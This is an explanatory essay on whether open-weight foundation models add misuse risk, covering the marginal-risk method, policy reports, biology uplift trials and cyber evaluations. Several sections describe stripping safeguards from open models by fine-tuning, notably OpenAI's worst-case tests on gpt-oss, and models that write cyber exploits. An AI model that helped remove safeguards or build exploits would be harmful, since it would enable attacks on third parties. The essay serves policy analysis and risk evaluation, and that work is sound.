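# "Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?": Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 argument and the evidence for it

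## What the post and its policy brief argued

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people then adapt to many uses. Examples include image generators and the language models behind chatbots. Some developers let anyone download their models, while others keep them on their own computers and offer access through a website or a programming interface. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued about whether downloadable models are too dangerous to permit.

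In December of that year Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave a sceptical answer in *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a post of about 500 words in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. The post announced a longer policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2023), which the two had written with eight others, most of them at Stanford. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the evidence for several of the most feared dangers of open models was weak, though they did not claim that open models are safe. They also thought some of the rules then under discussion would destroy open models without doing much about the harm already happening.

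### Weights and release

A user who downloads an open model gets its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Large models have billions of weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run, study and change the model without contacting the developer.

Bommasani and colleagues ranked the ways of releasing a model on a seven-step scale from closed to open. Google DeepMind's Flamingo was the most closed, since nobody outside the company could use it. Next came Inflection's chatbot Pi, which the public could use through a web page, and then OpenAI's GPT-4, which outside programmers could connect to their own software. With GPT-3.5, OpenAI also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour, but did not release the weights. Meta's Llama 2 was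 the first model on the scale whose weights people could download. BLOOM, from the BigScience project, also came with its training data and code, but with restrictions on use. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX came with its data and code too, and had no such restrictions.

In the brief, an open model is one with widely available weights, so Llama 2 is open and GPT-3.5 is closed. This is looser than "open source" in software, where the standard definition forbids restrictions on particular users or uses. Llama 2 counts as open even though Meta's licence restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Many products that the public uses every day count as closed.

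Open models are distinguished from closed ones by their weights because releasing the weights changes what a developer can do afterwards. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes the consequences. Users can customise the model for far less than it costs to train one, and can fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot take the weights back, because even if a hosting site deletes its copy, people who have already downloaded the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control. The developer also cannot see what people ask the model when they run it on machines they own or rent, which is useful to hospitals with confidential patient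 records but also to criminals.

The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can refuse requests, watch for abuse and ban accounts. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against overstating this advantage, because users can also trick closed models into ignoring their safeguards. Their comparison depends on how well those safeguards work, and in 2023 the safeguards did not work very well.

### The occasion

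On 21 September 2023 research centres at Princeton and Stanford held an online *Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models*. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues announced it in *Is the future of AI open or closed?*, which weighed the danger of an unprecedented concentration of power in a few companies against the likelihood that bad actors would find open models easier to misuse. *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* (Klyman 2023) reported that members of Congress had already asked Meta to explain why it released the weights of its LLaMA model, and that negotiators in Brussels were deciding whether the EU's AI Act should exempt open models. At the workshop the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said that the case for regulation should depend on the "marginal risk" of foundation models, the risk they add to what would exist without them. This became the central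 idea of the policy brief, which Ho co-wrote.

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, took no position on open models. Section 4.6 instead ordered a public consultation and a report, which the NTIA handled. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, published the brief on 13 December. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote it with Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang, Daniel Ho, Marietje Schaake, Kevin Klyman and Daniel Zhang of Stanford; Shayne Longpre of MIT; and Ashwin Ramaswami, a law student at Georgetown. The NTIA opened its consultation that week at an event where either Kapoor or Narayanan spoke.

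Others had already given the opposite advice. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some highly capable models may pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of openness, and that developers should not open-source such models, "at least not initially". The Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group, recommended against openly releasing the most capable models.

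### What the post claimed, and how the brief put it

The post begins with the benefits of open models, which it says help distribute power and increase innovation and transparency. On power, the brief argues that a closed developer decides which uses to allow, while users of an open model decide for themselves. It adds that a market built on a few closed models leaves many products dependent on the same one. Part of its argument about innovation is that some research, such as work on how models function internally, needs the weights. On transparency, its ten authors cite an index on which developers of open models scored on average 20 percentage points higher than developers of closed ones.

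These benefits are plausible, but Bommasani and colleagues do not hold them to the standard they set for risks. Some of the support comes from open-source software, where an EU study estimated that about €1 billion of investment had an economic impact of €65 to €95 billion, but they also stressed that open models are "not the same as" open-source software. The transparency index compares companies, so it is not evidence that publishing weights makes a company disclose more about its data or labour practices.

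The post and the brief make different claims about risk. In the post, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the evidence for several supposed risks, including biosecurity and cybersecurity, "is overstated". The brief's whole argument is based on "marginal risk", a term the post never uses, which means the risk that open models add relative to closed models or to older technologies such as search engines. The brief's ten authors found that evidence of this added risk "remains quite limited", but they said outright that this does not mean open models pose no risk. "Overstated" suggests that people have exaggerated something small, while "quite limited" leaves the size of the risk unknown, so someone who read only the post could easily feel more reassured than someone who read the brief.

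In the post, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that people had already used open models to create "vast amounts" of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They wanted policymakers to act at downstream choke points, which they thought were likely to be a more effective target than the model. These are places after the model where somebody can stop the harm, such as the platforms where people share the images. Their example was CivitAI, a site that let users post bounties for pornographic models of real people. The brief, however, describes it as "an open question" whether intervening at platforms works better for NCII and CSAM.

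The post and the brief differ most on regulation. According to the post, rules that require content provenance and make open developers liable for downstream harm "would lead to a de facto ban" on open models. According to the brief, liability and strict provenance requirements "may suppress" the open ecosystem. Of the two claims, the brief's reasoning supports the second, which predicts damage of unknown size.

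Kapoor and Narayanan ended by recommending investment in early warning indicators of future risk. Until evidence appears, they wrote, policymakers should be wary of rules that curb the benefits of open models "while doing nothing to reduce their harms". Hardly anybody would defend such a rule, so the strength of this advice depends on how well the actual proposals fit that description. The brief does make that case for image-based harms. One popular proposal was to license models that take a great deal of computing power to train, which would have missed the image generators behind NCII and CSAM because they take vastly less. The argument doesn't apply to biology and cyberattacks, where the feared models are the large ones.

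### The brief's verdict on each kind of misuse

Bommasani and colleagues took six misuse types one at a time. (Spear-phishing, in the table, means sending deceptive emails written for a particular target.)

| Misuse type | Verdict in December 2023 | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disinformation | No known evidence that open models make society more susceptible | The hard part is spreading false content, and online platforms control that |
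| Biological weapons | Evidence weak | The same information is on Wikipedia and in National Academies publications, and a weapon still takes expertise, equipment and laboratory experience |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers may gain, but defenders probably gain too | Models also help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities |
| Spear-phishing | Little reason to single out open models | Closed models can write the emails too, and filters, browsers and operating systems guard against the malware that does the damage |
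| Voice-cloning scams | Unclear, with some advantage to closed models | Nobody has shown that they beat traditional scams, but closed services can demand a credit card and trace audio to a user |
| NCII and CSAM | Apparently a distinct risk of open models, with documented harm | Open image models substantially lower the barrier, and closed models' safeguards and monitoring work relatively well here |

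The arguments differ in kind. The one for biology compares open models with an older source of information, and the one for NCII and CSAM compares them with closed models. For disinformation and phishing, much of the argument is instead about where to intervene, which is a separate matter from how much risk a model adds. Email filters can be the best defence against phishing even if open models make phishing a good deal worse. The cyber verdict is a prediction that defence will keep up with offence, supported mainly by a Google demonstration of AI-assisted bug-finding.

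Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledged a gap in the biology argument. Even if a fact is on Wikipedia, a model might help a novice more than Wikipedia does, because it can also select, explain and troubleshoot. They pointed to studies then under way that would compare models with the internet. The row therefore reflects how little anyone had measured by late 2023, and it was always likely to become outdated.

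### Liability, watermarks and training data

According to the policy brief, a rule that applies equally to all developers can still burden open ones much more. One example is liability for downstream use, which a proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley might have imposed. A closed developer can monitor customers and cut off the dangerous ones, and some closed developers were confident enough to protect customers against copyright claims. An open developer would be liable for how others use its model, even after they modify it to produce illegal content. Many open developers are also smaller and have less money than the leading closed companies.

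Proposals for provenance duties usually call for a watermark, a hidden signal in the output that lets software recognise it as machine-made. The watermarking methods available for language models in 2023 did not survive fine-tuning, and they worked only if users followed certain procedures. Open developers can neither prevent fine-tuning nor enforce those procedures, so they might be unable to meet a legal duty to watermark. Bommasani and colleagues thought that certifying trustworthy content was more promising, because it needs only the cooperation of people acting in good faith.

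Their third concern was training data. Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion, faced lawsuits over its use of the public LAION datasets, which allegedly contained the plaintiffs' work. A company that trains on the same material without disclosing it gives plaintiffs less evidence, so it runs a smaller legal risk than a more honest developer. The ten authors suggested that mandatory disclosure of training data might help in some cases. This is the strongest of the three arguments because it would only remove the legal advantage of secrecy, without giving open developers special treatment.

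The case for sparing open developers from liability is weaker. These developers have less control over how their models are used because they chose to give it up, and a law that excused them for lacking control would reward that choice. It would also leave victims to bear any harm. At the workshop, Peter Cihon of GitHub, a company that depends on open-source software, said that the vast capabilities of foundation models imply greater responsibility for developers. Klyman reported that Cihon wanted the EU to require risk assessments and technical documentation from all open developers, and more only from those above a threshold. A tiered rule like that burdens open developers without banning anything. Bommasani and colleagues asked governments to consult open developers before legislating, but did not ask for an exemption.

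### What followed

The longer paper that the post promised, led by Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step assessment method. The NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time", but collect and evaluate evidence and keep the option of restricting some models later.

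The NTIA adopted the marginal-risk test and made it stricter, counting only risks greater than those posed by closed models, by other technologies, and by existing open models. But it also saw a problem with waiting for proof. Researchers mostly study released models, so evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after its release, which cannot be undone. The NTIA's partial remedy, similar to the post's early warning indicators, was to monitor the capabilities of the leading closed models, since open models are likely to match them within months or years.

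The ten authors published a version of the brief in *Science* on 11 October 2024. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote in the abstract that policy proposals "may have an uneven impact" on open and closed models, an effect well short of a ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor widened the argument in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They opposed "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including bans on open weights. They argued that enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and training costs keep falling. They also argued that relying on a few models would create single points of failure. They preferred resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb and limit harm, and counted open releases among the measures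 that promote it. They conceded that open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one were ever built, and advised policymakers to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that nonproliferation is the wrong approach but objects that many of its opponents stop there, leaving the danger unaddressed. Toner proposes treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which to build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar argument in a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They wrote that open models were only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions might help in the short run but could not replace investment in defence. In 2023 they had doubted that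 open models added much risk. Their later doubt, that restriction could hold the risk off for long, could be justified even if the 2023 argument turns out to be wrong.

By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had partly changed their view of cyber risk. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they wrote that they had underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in domains such as cybersecurity, and that AI agents might plausibly upset the balance between attack and defence. The essay is about agents that companies run themselves, and they call for those companies to be liable for what their agents do. The change still matters for open models, because the brief's conclusion about cyber risk depended on defence keeping pace with attack.

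On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. They announced it under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Their concerns included misuse. In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026), they wrote that anyone could strip the safeguards from the newest model by the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and they cited an American developer's finding that the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own.

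Much of the foreword, though, is about dependence. The chairmen compared the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen feared that prices would rise once companies relied on the models, and noted that some large commercial users already had to negotiate separate terms under new licences. A company can keep using a copy it has already downloaded whatever Beijing decides, so the leverage comes mostly from future versions.

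This concern is about who built the model, so comparing open models with closed ones does not capture it. According to the chairmen, low prices and freedom to customise, which Bommasani and colleagues had listed as benefits, create dependence. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen's twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open models to compete with them. The chairmen did not propose ending open release.

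## How to measure the risk that open models add

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing the marginal risk of deliberate misuse. "Marginal" here means "additional", as in economics, and doesn't imply that the risk is small. At least one reader thought it did, and the authors had to explain that they had made no such claim.

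The paper had 25 authors from 16 organisations. Some worked for companies with a stake in open release, including Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where people download open models. Kapoor and colleagues published it that July as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It mainly contributes a procedure for judging evidence and contains very little new evidence.

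### Choosing the baseline

Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time when the attacker has only a search engine, 3% with a closed model and 5% with an open one. The open model adds 3 percentage points to the success rate if the baseline is the search engine, and 2 if the baseline is the closed model.

Both answers are correct, but they inform different decisions. A government deciding whether society would be better off without such models at all needs the comparison with the search engine. A developer choosing between publishing the weights and selling access needs the comparison with the closed model, since selling access is the alternative to publishing. The NTIA's test counts only risk beyond every existing alternative, so it gives at most 2 points here.

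The closed model's 3% rate depends on its safeguards. If attackers can bypass them, the rate might also be 5%, in which case the open model adds no risk.

Fine-tuning can also change the open model's figure. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend judging an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make by fine-tuning it. The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, developed the framework together. If fine-tuning raised the success rate with the open model to 7%, the gap over the closed model would double to 4 percentage points.

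Success rates also leave out the number of attempts. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts with the closed model, but 2,000 with the open one because it is cheap and nobody can ban them from it. If the success rate rises from 3% to 5%, successful attacks rise from 30 to 100, which more than triples the harm.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst applies six steps to one type of misuse at a time.

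1. Threat. The analyst names the harm, how someone would cause it, and who that someone is, since a lone hacker and a state-backed team have very different resources. Analysts who skip this step tend to lump different dangers together. Writing malware and finding flaws in other people's software are both "cybersecurity risks", for example, but evidence about one may not apply to the other.
2. Existing risk. The analyst estimates how much of this harm happens without open models. Otherwise it is easy to blame a model for harm that would have happened anyway.
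3. Existing defences. These can be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like the laws against distributing CSAM. An analyst who ignores them will count every phishing email that a model can write as a successful attack, including those that a filter would have caught.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. The analyst compares the open model with a stated baseline. Without a comparison, a demonstration that a model can do something dangerous can pass for evidence that releasing it makes the world more dangerous.
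5. Ease of new defence. People respond to new threats, sometimes with the help of the same models, as when researchers use them to build disinformation detectors. Skipping this step makes a danger that is easy to counter look as bad as one that is not.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst writes down what the verdict depends on, such as a forecast of how capable models will become or how cheap they will be to run. If nobody does this, two analysts can disagree without ever finding out why, and people may go on citing a verdict after the conditions behind it have changed.

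The threat step is harder for open models than it looks. As Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for anybody to download. An analyst who considers only unskilled attackers therefore still has to consider what skilled ones will make available to them.

### A worked example: searching for software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to one cyber threat, the use of a model to find security flaws in software automatically. They considered a range of attackers, from individual hackers to state-sponsored ones.

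The existing risk was considerable because attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program many unexpected inputs until something breaks. Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Organisations already protect their systems in layers, so that one flaw does not expose everything. They also run the same search tools to fix flaws before attackers find them, and some pay outsiders who report flaws.

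On marginal risk, the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models. Closed models are easier to monitor, but monitoring may not help much here, because security staff also look for flaws and a company can't easily tell whether a customer doing so is an attacker or a defender. The authors also showed ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 the same piece of real code with a known flaw, and both found it. This single example illustrates their view that the two kinds of model were similar, but it is weak evidence for it.

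New defences looked feasible. Researchers had used language models to increase the coverage of a popular fuzzer, and Google had used them to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders can also collect far more information about their own systems than attackers can.

The paper concluded that the marginal risk was low. In the last step, it stated three assumptions behind this conclusion: defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools for finding flaws, they would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), its other worked example, the paper reached the opposite conclusion.

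The assumption about access fits poorly with an argument about open models, because publishing the weights gives attackers and defenders the same model. Defenders keep an advantage only if they have something better, such as a stronger closed model, or use the same model more effectively. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until someone writes a fix and they install it. A model that finds flaws much faster could therefore favour attackers for a while even if both sides have it, so the cyber tests of 2026 matter a great deal for this verdict.

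### How seven earlier studies scored

The paper then used the six steps to assess earlier research, choosing one study that discussed openness for each of seven types of misuse. Six of them covered phishing (Hazell, 2023), disinformation (Musser, 2023), NCII (Lakatos, 2023), voice cloning (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), pandemic agents (Gopal et al., 2023) and CSAM (Thiel et al., 2023). For cyberattacks, the paper used part of a 2023 report in which Seger and colleagues advised against open-sourcing some highly capable models.

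| Study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of marginal risk | Ease of new defence | Assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazell (phishing) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Seger and colleagues (cyberattacks) | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Musser (disinformation) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Gopal and colleagues (pandemic agents) | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
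| Ovadya and Whittlestone (voice cloning) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Lakatos (NCII) | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Thiel and colleagues (CSAM) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Most described the threat well enough, but four gave no evidence of marginal risk, and only the CSAM study covered marginal risk fully.

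The study by Gopal and colleagues had the most gaps. They investigated whether people without training could use an open model to obtain a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and concluded that avoiding the spread of model weights "appears to be necessary". They did not compare the model's information with what is available on the internet, or examine whether someone could get the same help from a closed model by tricking or fine-tuning it. They mentioned some obstacles, such as how few researchers can assemble an influenza virus, but not the controls on buying raw materials. They also proposed legal liability and insurance as defences without evidence that either would work.

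In a blog post about the paper, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues called this study a cautionary tale. They noted that two later studies, by RAND and OpenAI, did include a comparison group with only internet access and found no significant advantage for people who also had a language model.

A low score does not refute a study, as Kapoor and colleagues said explicitly. Suppose 5% of people given an open model find what they need. The model adds nothing if 5% would also find it with only a search engine, and adds all 5 percentage points if none would. A study without a comparison group can't distinguish between these cases, so Gopal and colleagues may have been right about the danger even though their study could not show it. Kapoor and colleagues also warned in the blog post that evidence of minimal marginal risk today does not prove that risks will not arise later.

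The scores are weak evidence about research as a whole, since the authors picked one study per misuse type and judged it against a standard they had just designed. Some of the studies were meant to answer other questions. Still, the pattern is informative because most of these studies lacked a comparison, which a policymaker would need from such research.

### Does the phishing study really show no added risk?

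One reader of the blog post objected that the table recorded no evidence of marginal risk for Hazell's study, even though Hazell had shown that language models can help people send targeted phishing emails on a much larger scale.

Kapoor answered that the study showed that models help write phishing emails, but not that the emails get past spam filters and operating system protections, or that open models are worse than closed ones in this respect. The reader accepted that the study hadn't covered these points, but still expected a developer of closed models to catch more abuse than anyone could with an open one. One author replied that the text of a phishing email contains nothing malicious, and that the danger is in the link or attachment, which the model never processes. The author added that a model that refused to write any personalised, persuasive email would be useless to marketers.

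The reply was that a company running a closed service sees more than one email. It knows the account, everything else the account has asked for, and how those requests compare with other customers'. This seems right, and it is an advantage of closed models, although nobody in the exchange could say how large. Kapoor was also right that Hazell's study did not measure that advantage. The score is fair as long as people read "no evidence" as a description of one study, not an estimate of the risk.

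### The creeping baseline

A more serious objection is that each new open model can raise the baseline against which the next one is measured. Suppose five open models come out one after another, and each raises the success rate of an attack by one percentage point, from 2% before the first release to 7% after the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added only one point, even though the five models together added five.

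Bengio and colleagues (2025) called this a "boiling frog" scenario in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review backed by some 30 governments, and credited the point to a 2024 report by Seger and O'Dell for the think tank Demos. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that judging each open release against the previous one would be "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy", and that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. In the example above, risk grows by the same amount with each release, but if a rule let each model raise the risk by a fifth, it could reach about two and a half times its original level after five releases.

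The 2024 paper doesn't require a moving baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allowed any relevant comparison, even a hypothetical one, so an analyst could compare every new model with the world before the first release and report the full five points. But the moving baseline is the right one for deciding whether to stop the fifth model, because the first four are already out and nobody can recall them, so stopping the fifth prevents only one point of risk.

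As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues proposed deciding in advance how much risk is tolerable and checking each increase against that limit. If the limit were four points above the starting level, the fifth release would fail, even though it adds no more risk than the others did. They also noted that better defences can keep the added risk low as models improve, so the total does not have to rise. But somebody has to choose the limit, and according to Tse and colleagues, nobody had set out risk thresholds specifically for open models by late 2026.

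Closed models can move the baseline as well. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. Under that rule alone, a model of fixed ability would need less scrutiny as closed models improved, however dangerous it was. They guard against this with "red lines", outcomes that rule out release whatever other models are available. They also say that open models may need lower limits on dangerous capabilities than closed ones, because the developer cannot add protections after release.

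### Who has to prove what?

The six steps cover what to measure, but not what a government should do before the measurements exist. Kapoor and colleagues put most of the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They wrote that governments should have sufficient justification before imposing rules that are hard on open developers, and should consider further measures once research has shown a significant marginal risk. The AI Frontiers essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues similarly for permitting powerful open models by default, and restricting them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce.

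*Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the burden on the developer and says openness should follow "demonstrated safety". It argues that a release has "no undo button" and that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues more modestly that because a release is irreversible, everything a developer does beforehand matters more.

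Developers have reason to be cautious because they can always publish a model's weights later, but can't recall them if the model turns out to be harmful. But delay has downsides too, and a developer that had to prove safety against every conceivable misuse could never release anything. The evidence of safety required should therefore depend on how bad the worst plausible outcome is. It is reasonable to ask for much more testing of a model that might help someone start a pandemic than of one that might help someone write better spam.

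Developers can also gather evidence before they publish a model's weights, because publication can't be undone. Tse and colleagues report that in August 2026, Z.AI had vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 first, then gave other users access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is Z.AI's own account, but it shows that a developer can take on some of the burden of providing evidence and still release its model openly.

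### What the method leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues admitted several limits. Their method can't be used to weigh the added risk against the benefits of an open release, or to count what society loses if a developer keeps a model closed, so even a complete assessment isn't enough to decide whether to publish. The method also covers only known risks. It can help identify where several parties need to act together, such as the developers of image models and the platforms where people share the images, but it does nothing to make them do so.

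Leaving out unknown risks matters more than the paper's brief mention of this gap suggests. If a new danger is discovered after release, the developer can change or withdraw a closed model but not an open one. The two kinds of release therefore differ most when dangers are unforeseen. Leaving those dangers out makes open models look safer by comparison, while leaving out their benefits makes them look worse.

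The authors also excluded scenarios in which AI itself takes over, calling them speculative and mentioning them only in a footnote. Tse and colleagues also exclude loss of control, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They do cover accidents, which fall outside a method designed for deliberate misuse. For example, users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

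### How widely researchers use it

In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk, but they also found that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, more modestly describes marginal risk as "one approach" and warns that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one.

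In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. They cite the January 2025 report for this, so their claim adds no new evidence that practice had not changed since then. They also cite an exception from August 2025, when OpenAI fine-tuned open models for biological and cyber misuse and compared the results with open and closed baselines.

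## What controlled tests have found

The best-known biology trials compared people who had access to AI with people who had only the internet. Tests of the models themselves have mostly compared open models with closed ones.

### Biology trials with people

When Bommasani and colleagues wrote their brief in 2023, controlled tests were already under way, and the results of two came out in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research organisation, had small teams play attackers and plan a biological attack over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name. Experts scored the plans for feasibility, and those made with a language model did not score significantly better.

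At OpenAI, Patwardhan and colleagues gave 100 people written tasks about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half had doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and half were students. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse their requests. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed real effects of that size.

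Both trials tested planning on paper, but much of the difficulty of making a weapon is in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they had 153 novices attempt tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

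However, the novices with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference.

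A trial of this size also can't detect rare successes. Suppose AI triples a beginner's chance of completing a very hard project, from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. With 75 people in each group, there is about a 74% chance that nobody in either group succeeds, and the trial would find no effect. But the tripling would matter a lot if many thousands of people tried.

Hong and colleagues did not study skilled users, and the models they tested were well over a year old by the end of 2026. OpenAI was already more worried about its newer models in July 2025, when it began treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology. OpenAI defines that level as one where a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. None of the three trials compared an open model with a closed one, so they can't settle whether publishing weights makes biological attacks more likely.

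### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open language models, in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that developers had usually tested how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests. Those tests miss what attackers can do by fine-tuning the model afterwards.

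Wallace and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss if they had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not enough of either to build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it further on biology and, separately, on hacking.

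This design measures marginal risk because it compares the worst version of the new model with what an attacker could already get. The open baselines were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers, and the closed baseline was OpenAI's o3. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that does not refuse, as an upper limit on what someone could get by tricking the public version.

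The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It answered written questions about biological threats better than the experts OpenAI used for comparison, but was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training for that skill. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available.

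The baselines affect this conclusion in both directions. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models, so they probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of them. But comparing gpt-oss with the non-refusing o3 makes it look less risky, because the public could not use that version of o3. If the safeguards on the public o3 stopped many attackers, gpt-oss added more risk than the scores suggest.

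In the cybersecurity tests, the baseline was ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time. Extra training on 264 hacking puzzles raised gpt-oss's score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. The researchers also tried the models in five simulated computer networks, where an attack requires a long sequence of steps. Every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from problems such as managing time badly or giving up too early on approaches that were working, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

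An attacker can also try again after failing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Somebody searching for flaws in a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, but somebody attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

OpenAI was judging its own model, and the results contributed to its decision to release it. Still, the study made the comparison that most earlier research on open models lacked. The researchers also warned about the creeping baseline. They expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might eventually reach "High" capability.

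### The tests of GLM-5.3

A year later, open models were much better at hacking. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it was holding back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai wrote in its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, that this skill had developed faster than the company expected. Z.ai had also deliberately trained the skill by having the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

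GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. All the improvement came from further training, which more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting flaws. 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled. This complicates the result for gpt-oss, where further training had barely helped with hacking. Z.ai could probably train on a larger scale than the attacker OpenAI imagined, but its success shows that a model's scores at release can be well below what someone could later achieve by training the same weights further.

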